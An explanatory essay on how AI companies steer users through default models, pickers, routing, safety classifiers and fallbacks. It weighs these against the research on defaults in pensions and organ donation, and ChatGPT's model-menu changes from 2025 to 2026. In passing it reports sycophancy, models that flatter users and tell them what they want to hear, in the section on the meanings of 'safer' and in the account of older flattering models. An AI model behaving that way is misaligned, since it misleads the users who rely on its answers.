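# Defaults, friction and model routing as ways to steer AI users toward safer behavior

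## What decides which model answers you?

OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each offer several language models, the trained programs that write the replies. The models differ in how hard a problem they can solve, in tone (some flatter the user, others are brisk), in how readily they refuse, and in how much they cost to run. The user types into one box, and settings and software, some of them the user's but most of them the company's, determine which model receives the message.

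Since the choice of model changes the answer, a company can use it to steer people. It can start them on a more careful model and make a riskier one harder to reach. It can also switch models in the middle of a conversation, whereas a paper form or a shop shelf stays the same while someone is using it.

The question "Which household chemicals give off poisonous gas when you mix them?" might come from a parent clearing out a cupboard, someone who is thinking of suicide, or someone who wants to hurt a neighbor.

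### The path of one message

Which model answers depends first on the user's plan. In late November 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, free accounts and the cheap Go plan ran on Luna, the fastest and least expensive model of its family, with no access to the stronger Sol. The Plus plan added longer thinking, and the highest levels required a Pro or workplace account. OpenAI sets these limits and publishes them, but its pages don't always agree on the details. The same help page listed GPT-5.6 Luna for free users, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) had announced GPT-6 Luna for them in October. The plan also determines how much a subscriber can use a model before being switched to another. A subscriber on the $200 Pro plan who uses up the week's GPT-6 Pro messages moves automatically to an older model at medium effort. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI moved people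 who reached their limit on the everyday model to a "mini" model that it left out of the menu.

Within the plan, the message goes to the *default*, the option a user gets by doing nothing. Someone who opens a free ChatGPT account and starts typing gets Luna without choosing it. The company normally picks the default. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, the default for its Free and Pro plans when it released the model in June 2026. Fable 5 and 5.1, the most capable models listed for the programming tool Claude Code in Anthropic's *Model configuration*, are not the default on any plan, and a user has to ask for them by name. In a workplace account, the employer can also limit which models are available. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* describes how administrators turn models on or off for particular roles, and an employee may see only that a model is missing.

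The next factor is the *model picker*, the menu where a user chooses the model or how long it reasons. ChatGPT's picker offers Instant, Medium, High, Extra High and Pro. Claude's picker is beside the send button and, as Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* explains, offers a choice of model and effort level. It marks the recommended level "Default" and puts further models behind a line reading "More models". Raising the effort on a small model does not make it a large one, because the two settings control different things. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that choosing a model selects a fixed set of weights, the numbers produced by training, and therefore a range of ability, while effort controls how much work the model does on the request.

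The user decides here, but only among the models on the list, and some of those take more work to reach. A *legacy model* is an older model that a company keeps available after a newer one has become the default. When GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default in May 2026, paying users could keep using its predecessor for three months, but they had to find it in the configuration settings. That extra step is a small example of *friction*, which is effort, delay, cost or an identity check placed between a user and an option. Claude Code can add friction through cost, since its model list can show the note "Requires usage credits" next to Fable, depending on the user's plan.

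A *sticky setting* stays the same across messages or sessions until someone changes it. Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization* gives an example from its Enterprise plan. An employer sets Sonnet 4.6 as the default, an employee switches one conversation to the stronger Opus 4.7, and the employee's next conversations then open on Opus. If the employer later changes the default, the new default overwrites the employee's choice. The employer can also have every new conversation open on the default, in which case the employee can still choose Opus but has to switch again in each new conversation. Claude Code offers both kinds of choice in one menu, where pressing Enter saves a model for future sessions and pressing "s" applies it to the current one only. The picker shows which model is active, but usually not whether the user, an employer or the AI company chose it.

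The content of a message first matters at the *router*, software that chooses which model answers each message. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) described a router that weighed the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it on measured correctness, which responses users preferred, and when users switched models by hand. A router trained on those preferences and switches learns partly what people like, which may not be what is good for them. By September 2026 OpenAI had stopped automatically moving people from quick answers to longer reasoning on its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, though ChatGPT can still switch models for safety.

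That exception is *safety routing*, which sends a message to a model judged safer for its topic, whatever model the user chose. Safety routing might act on the question about household chemicals if it came after an hour of talk about hopelessness. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the first version in a September 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The system switched models temporarily, for single messages, when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The technology news site The Decoder pointed out that users got no notice at the moment of the switch. That made it a *silent intervention*, a change of model or a weakening of its answers that the user is not told about when it happens. Answering users who ask has some value, but they have to suspect a switch before they would ask about it.

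The message may also go through a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that sorts messages into categories such as flagged and not flagged. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its stronger models, and according to its article *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, they check everything the model reads, including memory, search results and attached files. A document attached to the parent's innocent question could therefore cause the classifier to flag it. A harmless message that gets flagged is called a *false positive*. The company sets the threshold for flagging, and the user sees only what happens afterward.

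For some cybersecurity and biology requests, OpenAI runs a further automated check and shows the user a notice that the request needs more time. The notice may let the user choose to retry on a faster, less capable model. OpenAI has said that it will not silently switch models through this control. If an account sends enough flagged requests in a short period, OpenAI may run the extra checks on everything the account sends, whatever the subject, until the activity subsides.

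Anthropic usually responds to a flagged request with a *fallback*, which means re-running it on a less capable model. (OpenAI also uses the word for the switch that happens when someone reaches a usage limit.) For example, a flagged biology question to Fable 5 goes to Opus 5, and a flagged request for attack software goes to the older Opus 4.8. The picker then stays on the weaker model, which the user didn't choose, for the rest of the conversation unless they change it back. If users turn off automatic switching, Fable still doesn't answer the flagged request. The conversation pauses, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model themselves.

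The label on the answer comes last. After a fallback, Claude shows a notice that the model has changed and marks the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. With ChatGPT's safety routing, as Turley described it, users had to ask which model was answering. The label matters because the model picker can only show what the user selected, and several of the layers below the picker can overrule that selection.

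### One menu, three designs

Suppose a company wants people to move from an old, flattering model to a newer, steadier one. It could make the new model the default in the model picker and list the old one just below, under its own name, so that anyone who wants it can select it with one click. This is a *nudge*, a design that predictably changes behavior without removing options or making them much harder or more expensive to choose.

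If the company moved the old model three screens deep into the settings and reset the user's choice at the start of every chat, a subscriber who pays for access to that model would face *sludge*, friction that keeps people from something they want or are entitled to. No particular number of clicks turns a nudge into sludge, and people will disagree about borderline cases.

The company could also leave the old model's name at the top of the picker but send messages to the new one without telling users. The menu would then be a *dark pattern*, an interface design that deceives or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. Users would believe they were talking to the old model and may act on the advice accordingly. They would still be deceived if the new model gave better advice, though the deception might do less harm.

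Friction can serve a legitimate purpose. Anthropic asks life-science organizations to complete a verification program before it gives them fuller access to its most capable models for biology. This takes honest laboratories some time, but the check exists because not every applicant is honest. Some steering restricts users' choices rather than nudging them, and a defense of nudging does not cover those restrictions. For example, free ChatGPT users cannot select Sol at all, and users whose requests are blocked by Fable's classifiers cannot choose to have Fable answer them anyway.

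### Two meanings of "safer"

When a company moves someone to a "safer" model, "safer" may mean that the model treats the person better. Such a model is less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling people what they want to hear. On prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke flattery, GPT-5 cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. This is OpenAI's own test, and it measures the model's replies, not how users fared afterward. A safer model also handles distress better. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to interpret a message in light of earlier signs of trouble, so that it can calm the conversation and guide the person toward support. Such a model would detect that the sender of the household-chemicals question might be in danger.

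"Safer" can also mean that the model gives less help with dangerous work, such as building malware or a biological weapon. In this sense, the safer model is often the weaker one. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the blocks on Fable "intentionally broad", and they cover a large fraction of the biology questions that could serve either medicine or harm. The Opus model that takes over can often answer the blocked questions. It is acceptable, even if it is no more cautious than Fable, because its best answer would add less to what a dangerous person could do. OpenAI's optional retry follows the same logic, since the faster model it offers does not go through the extra check.

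The two senses can pull in opposite directions. When OpenAI began routing messages that showed acute distress, it sent them to more capable reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and only later to an improved version of its quick model. Anthropic's fallbacks send people to less capable models. A model can do well on both counts, but each needs a separate test. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor and was much worse at cybersecurity tasks than the Opus models of the time. Being worse at cybersecurity is no reason to think Sonnet would respond better to someone in a crisis.

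### Whom the steering serves

A company may steer users to protect them, for example by moving a suicidal person's message to a model trained for such conversations. It may also do so to protect other people, by keeping its strongest model from writing attack software, or to serve itself, by starting free accounts on the model that costs it least.

These purposes need different defenses. *Paternalism* means interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good. A company is being paternalistic if it overrides an adult's preference for a flattering model because it thinks the flattery is harmful. Blocking malware isn't paternalistic, because it protects people other than the user. Both can annoy users, including legitimate security researchers whose work is blocked. Psychologists use the word *reactance* for the urge to resist when a freedom seems to be taken away. For example, a subscriber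 who hardly used an old model may want it badly when the company removes it.

One measure can serve several purposes. In August 2026 OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats along with the cheaper Luna, which lowered its cost per answer while giving users more answers. Motives are harder to separate in Anthropic's classifiers for Opus 5.5. They cover biology and cyberattacks, but they also block distillation, here meaning attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which a rival could use to train its own model. Blocking these attempts protects Anthropic's investment, and it may also protect the public if the copy would lack the original's safeguards.

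## How strongly do defaults hold?

A safer default model protects people only if they stay on it. For more than two decades, economists and psychologists have studied how often people stay with a default, especially in retirement saving and organ donation. The first studies found very large effects, but later studies found smaller ones, and researchers still disagree about how much smaller.

### Pensions and organs

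Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account funded by a share of each paycheck. Employees traditionally had to fill in a form to join. Under automatic enrollment, the employer signs up all new employees at a preset saving rate and in a preset fund, and lets them opt out. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large company that switched to automatic enrollment. According to *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), 86% of the company's new employees took part when the plan was the default, and 50% when it was not. Many of those enrolled by default also kept the preset rate and fund, a combination few employees had chosen before the switch. The default brought in people who would have stayed out, but it may also have kept others saving at a lower rate than they would have chosen.

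Some employees who don't join a retirement plan right away join later without being enrolled automatically. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* charts saving among employees who joined a company before it introduced automatic enrollment. About 25% were saving after one month, 55% after two months and 80% after twenty. In a comparison made in the first months, the default therefore appears to add some savers who would soon have signed up anyway.

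For *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. A third group had to choose with no answer filled in, and 79% agreed. Most respondents seem to have been willing already, and the opt-in default kept many of them from agreeing.

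Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. In those where citizens had to opt in, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had consented to organ donation. In the opt-out countries, the figure was between 86% and nearly 100%. The chart of these results became famous, and people often misread it. In *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, Collins quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing it as the percentage of people "willing to donate their organs". But in an opt-out country, the figure counts everyone who has not objected, including people who have never thought about it.

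The effect on actual donations is much less clear. Johnson and Goldstein (2004), in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*, found more donations under opt-out rules. The difference was statistically significant but far smaller than the gap in apparent agreement. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs. Deliberate registration may also make donation more likely than presumed consent does. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite records from New England, where donors opt in, showing that hospitals recovered organs from medically suitable patients 32 to 44 percentage points more often when the patient had registered. Part of that gap may reflect families who would have agreed anyway.

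The share of accounts that open on the safer AI model is comparable to the rate of registered consent in organ donation. It does not measure whether users come to less harm, which is the outcome comparable to a transplant.

### Why people stay

Researchers usually give three reasons why defaults work, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. Staying with the default takes less effort than switching (ease). People also read the default as a recommendation from whoever set it (endorsement). It becomes their reference point, so they notice what they would lose by leaving it more than what they would gain (endowment). The three can operate together, but they lead to different predictions about a choice of AI model.

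If people keep the default because switching takes effort, it should hold best among casual users. Clicking may take less effort than working out whether "High" or "Extra High" would do better on the question at hand, which most people can't quickly check. Moving the picker deeper into the settings should keep more people on the default, even if their opinions of the models don't change. Resetting the choice in every new conversation should also help, because users would have to repeat the effort each time.

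If people keep defaults because they read them as recommendations, the forecast is different. Madrian and Shea suspected that employees took the preset fund as investment advice. Claude's picker makes the advice explicit by showing "Default" beside the recommended effort level. Newcomers who trust the company are likely to follow such a label, even when switching takes one click. Users who think the company chose the model because it is cheap to run are likely to give the label less weight, and moving the picker would not change their minds.

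A user's reference point depends on their history. Someone who opened a ChatGPT account yesterday compares other models with the default, and needs a reason to accept slower replies or a different tone. Someone who has talked to an older model for a year compares the new default with that model. The effort of switching keeps this long-time user on the new default, while the sense of loss sends them into the settings to look for the old one. A default that works well on new accounts may therefore do poorly on existing ones.

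To find out which mechanism matters most, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score 58 sets of results for how much each default was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults that looked like recommendations or like the status quo had larger effects, though the status quo result weakened under a different statistical method. Ease made no detectable difference to the size of the effect. This is only weak evidence that effort doesn't matter, because the experiments seldom varied how hard it was to switch. Governments do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarized statement.

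### The dispute over size

Studies in this field often report effects as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If about half of people would say yes to a yes-or-no choice anyway, a *d* of 0.1 corresponds to a change of roughly five percentage points.

In a meta-analysis of defaults alone, which pooled 58 results covering 73,675 people, Jachimowicz and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.68. In the studies with a yes-or-no outcome, an opt-out default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points compared with an opt-in one. The effect varied widely across the 58 results. Forty-six were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to choose the preselected option.

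*The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies of all kinds of nudges, from reminders and nutrition labels to defaults, with over two million participants. The average effect size was 0.43 after a correction to the published paper. Defaults had a larger effect than most nudges, at 0.62 in the version first published. That version also estimated that about 15% of nudges would backfire.

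Mertens and colleagues saw signs of *publication bias*, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish successes and leave failures unpublished, and judged it moderate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) judged the bias severe in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They reanalyzed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how studies go unpublished, and the overall effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04.

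Publication bias can greatly exaggerate the effects found in small trials. Suppose a researcher compares 100 people who receive a nudge with 100 who don't, and about half of each group says yes. Chance alone often produces a gap of several percentage points, so only a gap of about 14 points or more is statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, most such trials will not find a significant result, and those that do will show a gap of at least 14 points. Someone who reads only the significant results will think the nudge is about three times as strong as it is. The exaggeration is much smaller in large trials because they can detect a gap of 5 points.

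*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials published in academic journals with trials that journals had not selected. The latter were 126 experiments on 23 million people, taken from the records of two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test nudges for governments. Nudges in the journals raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the nudge units' trials, the average was 1.4 points, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from October 2026. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Most of the rest came from differences in the nudges and their purposes.

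The estimates differ partly because some researchers corrected for missing failures and others did not, and partly because they measured different things. A letter that reminds people to pay a fine and a form that enrolls them in a pension are both nudges, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same effect. The statistics blog Data Colada objected to the average of Mertens and colleagues on such grounds. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) made the same objection to the 8.7 points in a second post on the blog, *Meaningless Means #2*, and added that some of the underlying studies were not valid tests of nudging.

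The skeptical figures from Maier and colleagues are also weaker evidence about defaults than their title suggests, because the team did not report a separate estimate for defaults. The nearest category, changes to how options are arranged, had an estimated effect of 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, which includes both no effect and an effect of about 20 percentage points. When they kept only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23. In *Rejoinder*, published on Bayesian Spectacles, the team later wrote that they would retitle the article "No Overall Evidence", since their analysis had not shown that all nudges fail.

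Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the correction itself. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, 91% of the results are positive. The correcting models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a center near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. But the data would look much the same if most nudges did a little good, a few did a lot and hardly any did harm. Using only the positive results, Replication Index estimates a corrected average of 0.37, with a range from 0.14 to 0.60. This is a fair criticism of the near-zero average, but the new estimate is of limited use to a company about to change a default, because the company does not know in advance whether its own result will be positive.

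The same data include a study with an inflated effect size. A cafeteria served larger portions on some days, and customers ate more. The effect entered the meta-analysis as a *d* of 3.08, which was so high because *d* is divided by the variation in scores, and the scores hardly varied, since everyone who cleared the plate had the same one. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80.

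Recent syntheses of meta-analyses have not settled the question. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, listed in New Economics Papers (2025), covers training in decision skills as well as nudges. It puts the average effect at 0.063 after correcting for publication bias, or about three percentage points, with large unexplained differences. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes another synthesis, of fourteen meta-analyses and 1,638 studies. Its average effect was 0.27, but fell to almost nothing after a correction for the inflated results of small studies. That correction can overshoot. The category that includes defaults had the highest average in this synthesis, 0.40, but the difference from the other categories was not statistically reliable.

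There is better evidence that defaults are among the stronger nudges than there is for any particular estimate of their strength. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the studies they had collected for publication bias and found, if anything, that studies with *larger* effects were missing, but they warned that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. An AI company that expected 27 points from a new default would be relying on an average across studies of forms and purchases, which are quite unlike a model picker, so it would do better to test the change on its own users.

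### After the first choice

Most of these experiments record one decision, but a pension matters decades later. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied how much of the early effect lasts. Several of them did the earlier work that made automatic enrollment popular. They looked at nine companies that had introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in the saving rate, or both, and compared 62,430 employees who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. For each employee, they calculated the steady saving rate that would have produced the money the person kept.

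Earlier methods implied that automatic enrollment raised saving by 2.6% of income, but the gain was only 0.6% under a fuller accounting. Employees who weren't automatically enrolled raised their saving rates over time and closed much of the gap. Many people left their jobs early and forfeited some of their employer's contributions, and departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts.

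The yearly increases fared worst. An earlier study had found that about 85% of employees accepted them when they were the default, but it had mostly counted people who had not opted out before the first increase was due. When Choi and colleagues checked 21 companies on the due date, the increase took effect for only 43% of employees. By the third year, the figure was 29%. Nine companies are a small sample, and records from Vanguard, a large manager of such plans, show acceptance of around 60%. Even with Vanguard's higher rates, the combined policies would have added only 1.1% of income.

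An AI company could also overestimate a default's effect by counting how many people are on it in its first week. Some of them would have found the better model without help, and others will leave later. A more informative measure is the share of a person's messages that the safer model answers over several months, compared with the share for similar people who started on a different default. Unlike the pension plans, the company can open every new conversation on the default, as employers can with Claude's Enterprise plan, which reverses a user's switch to another model. The default's effect would then look strong in the usage figures, although some users would have switched away several times.

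### Where defaults lose their hold

Defaults should be weakest where people already know what they want. According to *In the Literature* (2005), Johnson and Goldstein reasoned that if people had held firm views on organ donation, the wording of the form would have made little difference. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reviews later research that also found that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favors. Whether people are told about the nudge matters much less. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects in consumer purchases than in environmental choices, and guessed that people hold their consumer preferences more loosely.

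Most people probably have no firm preference about which of two models plans their holiday, so a default can determine which one they use. A default is less likely to change the choice of users who are strongly attached to one model. If the aim is to move people away from a model that flatters them, the new default may have the least effect on those who most enjoy the flattery.

Defaults should also be weaker when switching takes little effort or money, though direct evidence is limited because experiments rarely vary either one. Choi and colleagues note that the minimum default pension contribution in Britain rose from 2% to 8% of income without a significant rise in opting out. But opting out had also become more expensive, because employees who left gave up a larger contribution from their employer, and this may have kept some of them enrolled. Whether people notice a change may matter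 as much as what they lose by switching. Choi and colleagues suspect that the yearly increases failed so often in their sample because employees could hardly miss the date of each increase. By the same reasoning, the notice "You are now using a new model" would prompt some users to switch back who would otherwise have kept using the new model.

Software details also affect how strongly a default holds. When an employee changes a saving rate by hand, Voya and Empower, two of the firms that run these plans, cancel the automatic increases. Vanguard asks whether the employee wants the increases, with the previous answer already selected. An AI company faces a similar decision when it introduces a new default to users who once picked a model by hand, and any rule it chooses will steer some users who never see the rule.

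Distrust weakens the recommendation implied by a default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who suspected that whoever set them wanted something different from what they themselves wanted. They also cite work showing that an opt-out default can reduce uptake of the option it preselects. AI companies give users some grounds for such suspicion. Free ChatGPT accounts run on the model that costs OpenAI least, and a user who knows this may doubt that the default is meant to benefit them, even when it is.

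## What did ChatGPT's changing model menu show?

OpenAI rebuilt ChatGPT's model menu about ten times between August 2025 and October 2026, while its audience grew from 700 million people a week to a billion. Each version changed what users got by default or how much effort it took to choose something else. These changes were *natural experiments*, in which someone changes people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to research and researchers compare what people did before and after. The evidence is limited because OpenAI often changed several things in the same week and has published very few numbers on what followed. But those numbers come from people using a real model picker, unlike the evidence from pension studies.

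### From menu to router and back

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers chose among models with names such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which gave newcomers little idea of what each model was good for. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the old picker a "very confusing mess". In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) blamed the picker for keeping people on the default. Many users had stayed on GPT-4o, by then a year old, and never encountered the better models in the same list.

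On August 7, OpenAI released GPT-5 and retired eight older models without notice. A router now chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, both under the name GPT-5. Subscribers could still pick GPT-5 Thinking manually, but free users had no model picker. The next day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By August 12, the menu offered "Auto" (the router), "Fast" and "Thinking". GPT-4o was back in every subscriber's picker, and a "Show additional models" switch in the web settings restored o3 and several others.

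Most of the later changes were about who decides when ChatGPT should spend extra time reasoning. The table uses the dates in OpenAI's release notes.

| Date | Plans | What led to longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 7, 2025 | Subscribers | The user picked a reasoning model by name |
| August 7, 2025 | All consumer plans | The router decided; subscribers could also pick GPT-5 Thinking |
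| August 12, 2025 | Subscribers | The router decided under "Auto", the user under "Fast" or "Thinking" |
| December 11, 2025 | Free and Go | The user picked "Thinking" from a tools menu |
| March 17, 2026 | Plus, Pro and workplace plans | The user picked "Thinking"; automatic switching became an option under "Configure" |
| June 10, 2026 | Plus and Pro | The user picked "Medium" or higher; a setting let "Instant" move up to "Medium" |
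| August 2026 | Free and Go | The user pressed a "Think" button |
| September 14, 2026 | Plus and Pro | The user moved a slider; automatic switching up from "Instant" ended |

OpenAI did not bring the router back to these plans when it introduced GPT-6 in October 2026 or GPT-6.2 on November 17. According to OpenAI's help pages, typing "think harder", which people did in 2025 to influence the router, no longer changes the thinking level on Plus and Pro. Automatic reasoning is still available in some workplaces. The Business plan has a setting for it called "Higher intelligence", and OpenAI makes an exception for Enterprise workspaces with specialized medical routing.

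### Altman's figures

On August 10, 2025, three days after the launch, Altman posted that the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. Willison (2025) took the starting figures as a sign that few people had used the old picker to switch from GPT-4o to a more capable model. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) concluded that large numbers of people weren't using AI to its fullest.

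At first, even among people who paid for better models, 93% used no reasoning model on a given day, which is what a strong default would produce. But some of them didn't need one, since a recipe or a birthday message doesn't take much reasoning. A daily share also understates how many people ever switch. If every subscriber opened ChatGPT every day, and those who used a reasoning model did so on just one day a week, a daily share of 7% could add up to 49% over the week. The real weekly share was probably much lower, but a good many people could still have understood the menu and used it sparingly.

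The increases are harder to explain. Among free users, use of reasoning models rose at least sevenfold, and the router is the obvious cause because these users had no model picker. What counted as "using" a reasoning model had also changed. Before the launch, people generally had to select one. Afterward, they were counted if the router selected one for even a single message, whether or not they noticed. The increase among free users therefore mostly reflects the router's choices and is poor evidence that people had come to want more reasoning.

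Other things besides the router could also explain the rise in reasoning use among Plus users. They could still pick Thinking by hand, and Willison noted that the professor Ethan Mollick was already telling people to do so. The launch also made people curious, and OpenAI had just removed the old models, so people who would have stayed with GPT-4o had to try something new. OpenAI cut the number of reasoning messages for Plus users at launch, and Altman announced a large increase in that number alongside the figures, in posts quoted by LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Increasing Rate Limits for Reasoning*. August 10 was a Sunday, and weekend users may ask different questions from people at work during the week. OpenAI was also still rolling out GPT-5, and Altman did not say which days he was comparing.

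OpenAI could have settled much of this by keeping the old menu for a random half of users. It does run tests of this general kind, since it has described its changes to thinking time as "based on ongoing experiments", but it gave no results with that description. Even a well-designed test of usage would not show whether people got better answers, because a router can raise reasoning use to 7% of users and still choose the wrong messages for reasoning.

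The December change could have helped test whether the router caused the rise in reasoning use among free users. If it did, their use should have dropped when OpenAI removed the router, except among people who had learned to want reasoning. OpenAI's announcement included no figures on this. It gave the reason as "To maximize choice", which is odd because the change removed an automatic upgrade without adding an option. The announcement said free users could "still" select Thinking by hand.

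Speed is a more likely reason. Subscribers had already told OpenAI that GPT-5 Thinking took longer than they liked, and in January 2026 the company shortened the standard thinking time, saying users preferred faster responses. Cost is another, because reasoning takes more computing and free users pay no subscription. Both reasons favored the same decision, so we can't tell from it which mattered more.

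Two smaller changes would have made better experiments, because OpenAI changed less at once. In September 2025, it let subscribers choose the thinking time and made "Standard" the new default. The previous default for Plus became an option called "Extended". Users who did nothing moved down a level, but they could restore the old level by changing one setting, which ChatGPT then saved. In April 2026, OpenAI moved the model picker on the web from the top of the screen to the message box. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model* said that few people had known about the old menu and predicted that they would now use the options a lot more. If people stay on a default because switching takes effort, use of the options should have risen. OpenAI's notes on the two changes contain no usage figures.

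### How many people are 0.1% of users?

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2, "with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o ...", but did not specify which users the percentage was based on.

The 0.1% figure most naturally refers to all ChatGPT users, but most of them couldn't select GPT-4o, which was available only to paying users. If 5% of users pay (a round number chosen for illustration), then 5,000 out of 100,000 users can select GPT-4o and 100 do so on a given day, which is 2% of those with the choice. That share would be 3.3% if 3% of users pay, and 1% if 10% pay. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of *paying* users, the share is 0.1%, or five of the 5,000 paying users in the first example.

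At the assumed 5%, the two readings differ by a factor of twenty. If the base is everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week, between 700 million and a billion people, the first reading gives roughly 700,000 to a million people a day, and the second gives 35,000 to 50,000. A smaller base, such as the people who use ChatGPT on a given day, would lower both estimates.

Other details raise or lower the share. In Enterprise and education accounts, older models appear only if an administrator has turned them on, so some paying users had no choice either. People who returned to GPT-4o once a week for their fiction are missing from most days' counts. But OpenAI may have counted people as "choosing" GPT-4o when they had only left it selected. People who picked GPT-4o also didn't always get an answer from it, because OpenAI was routing some emotional conversations to other models.

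On either reading, nearly everyone who could have used GPT-4o on a given day used something else, less than six months after it had been the default for most users. Either a strong default or a better successor would produce that result, and OpenAI said it had used feedback from GPT-4o's admirers to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The percentage is fair evidence that the retirement affected a small minority, but it doesn't measure how much each of them lost, which is what the protests were about.

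### Which choices last

When OpenAI retires a model, users keep their saved conversations, but a different model writes any new replies. In August 2025, old GPT-4o chats reopened in GPT-5, o3 chats in GPT-5 Thinking and o3-pro chats in GPT-5 Pro. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.1 chats in March 2026 and GPT-5.2 chats in June. This moves people more powerfully than any default, because they can't switch back to the retired model.

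OpenAI now generally keeps a model for 90 days after a successor appears, but the old model tends to become harder to find. OpenAI moved GPT-5 into a "Legacy models" dropdown in November 2025, and from March 2026 legacy models were under "Configure". By May, subscribers could reach o3 and GPT-4.5 only through the model settings, and OpenAI was retiring both as "older models with limited usage". That reasoning is partly circular, because people will use a model less if they have to search for it, whatever its merits. This criticism applies less to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had put back in the main picker for subscribers in August 2025.

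OpenAI can also change what a setting does without changing its name. When it shortened the standard thinking time on January 10, 2026, it accidentally shortened "Extended" as well, and didn't restore it until February 4. For more than three weeks, subscribers who had saved "Extended" got less reasoning than before. TechRadar found another problem in the spring menu, where "Instant" ran GPT-5.3 while "Thinking" ran the newer GPT-5.5, so users who thought they were choosing only a speed were also choosing a model generation.

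In ChatGPT's late 2026 menu, a subscriber can select "Latest" or a named model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-6 arrived, OpenAI moved the "Latest" users to it at the same thinking level and kept the others on the models they had named. This respects both choices, provided people understood that "Latest" meant whatever OpenAI released next, but some probably picked it because they liked the model it ran that day.

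Developers face the same choice when they connect their software to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets one program send requests to another. They can use a *moving alias*, a name that the company redirects to newer versions, or a *pinned version*, which stays fixed until the company retires it. In November 2025 OpenAI announced an alias for GPT-5.1 Instant, "gpt-5.1-chat-latest". An alias brings safety improvements to an app without any work by its developer, but it brings mistakes just as quickly. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a new version of o4-mini within a week in June 2025 because its monitoring had detected more flagged content. A developer who uses a pinned version avoids such mistakes but also misses safety improvements.

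The API also limited what OpenAI could achieve by removing GPT-4o from the menu. OpenAI left the API unchanged when it retired the model from ChatGPT, so other companies' chat apps could keep offering it. Willison had predicted in August 2025 that a "small but determined rush" of users might move to such apps.

OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a single switch that lets a workplace administrator add older models to everyone's picker for a limited transition period. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise models limit* describes controls over automatic routing, though not every workspace has them. In March 2026, Enterprise customers could also make GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, the default for "Auto". An employee who picked "Auto" might then have blamed OpenAI for a weak answer from a model the employer had chosen.

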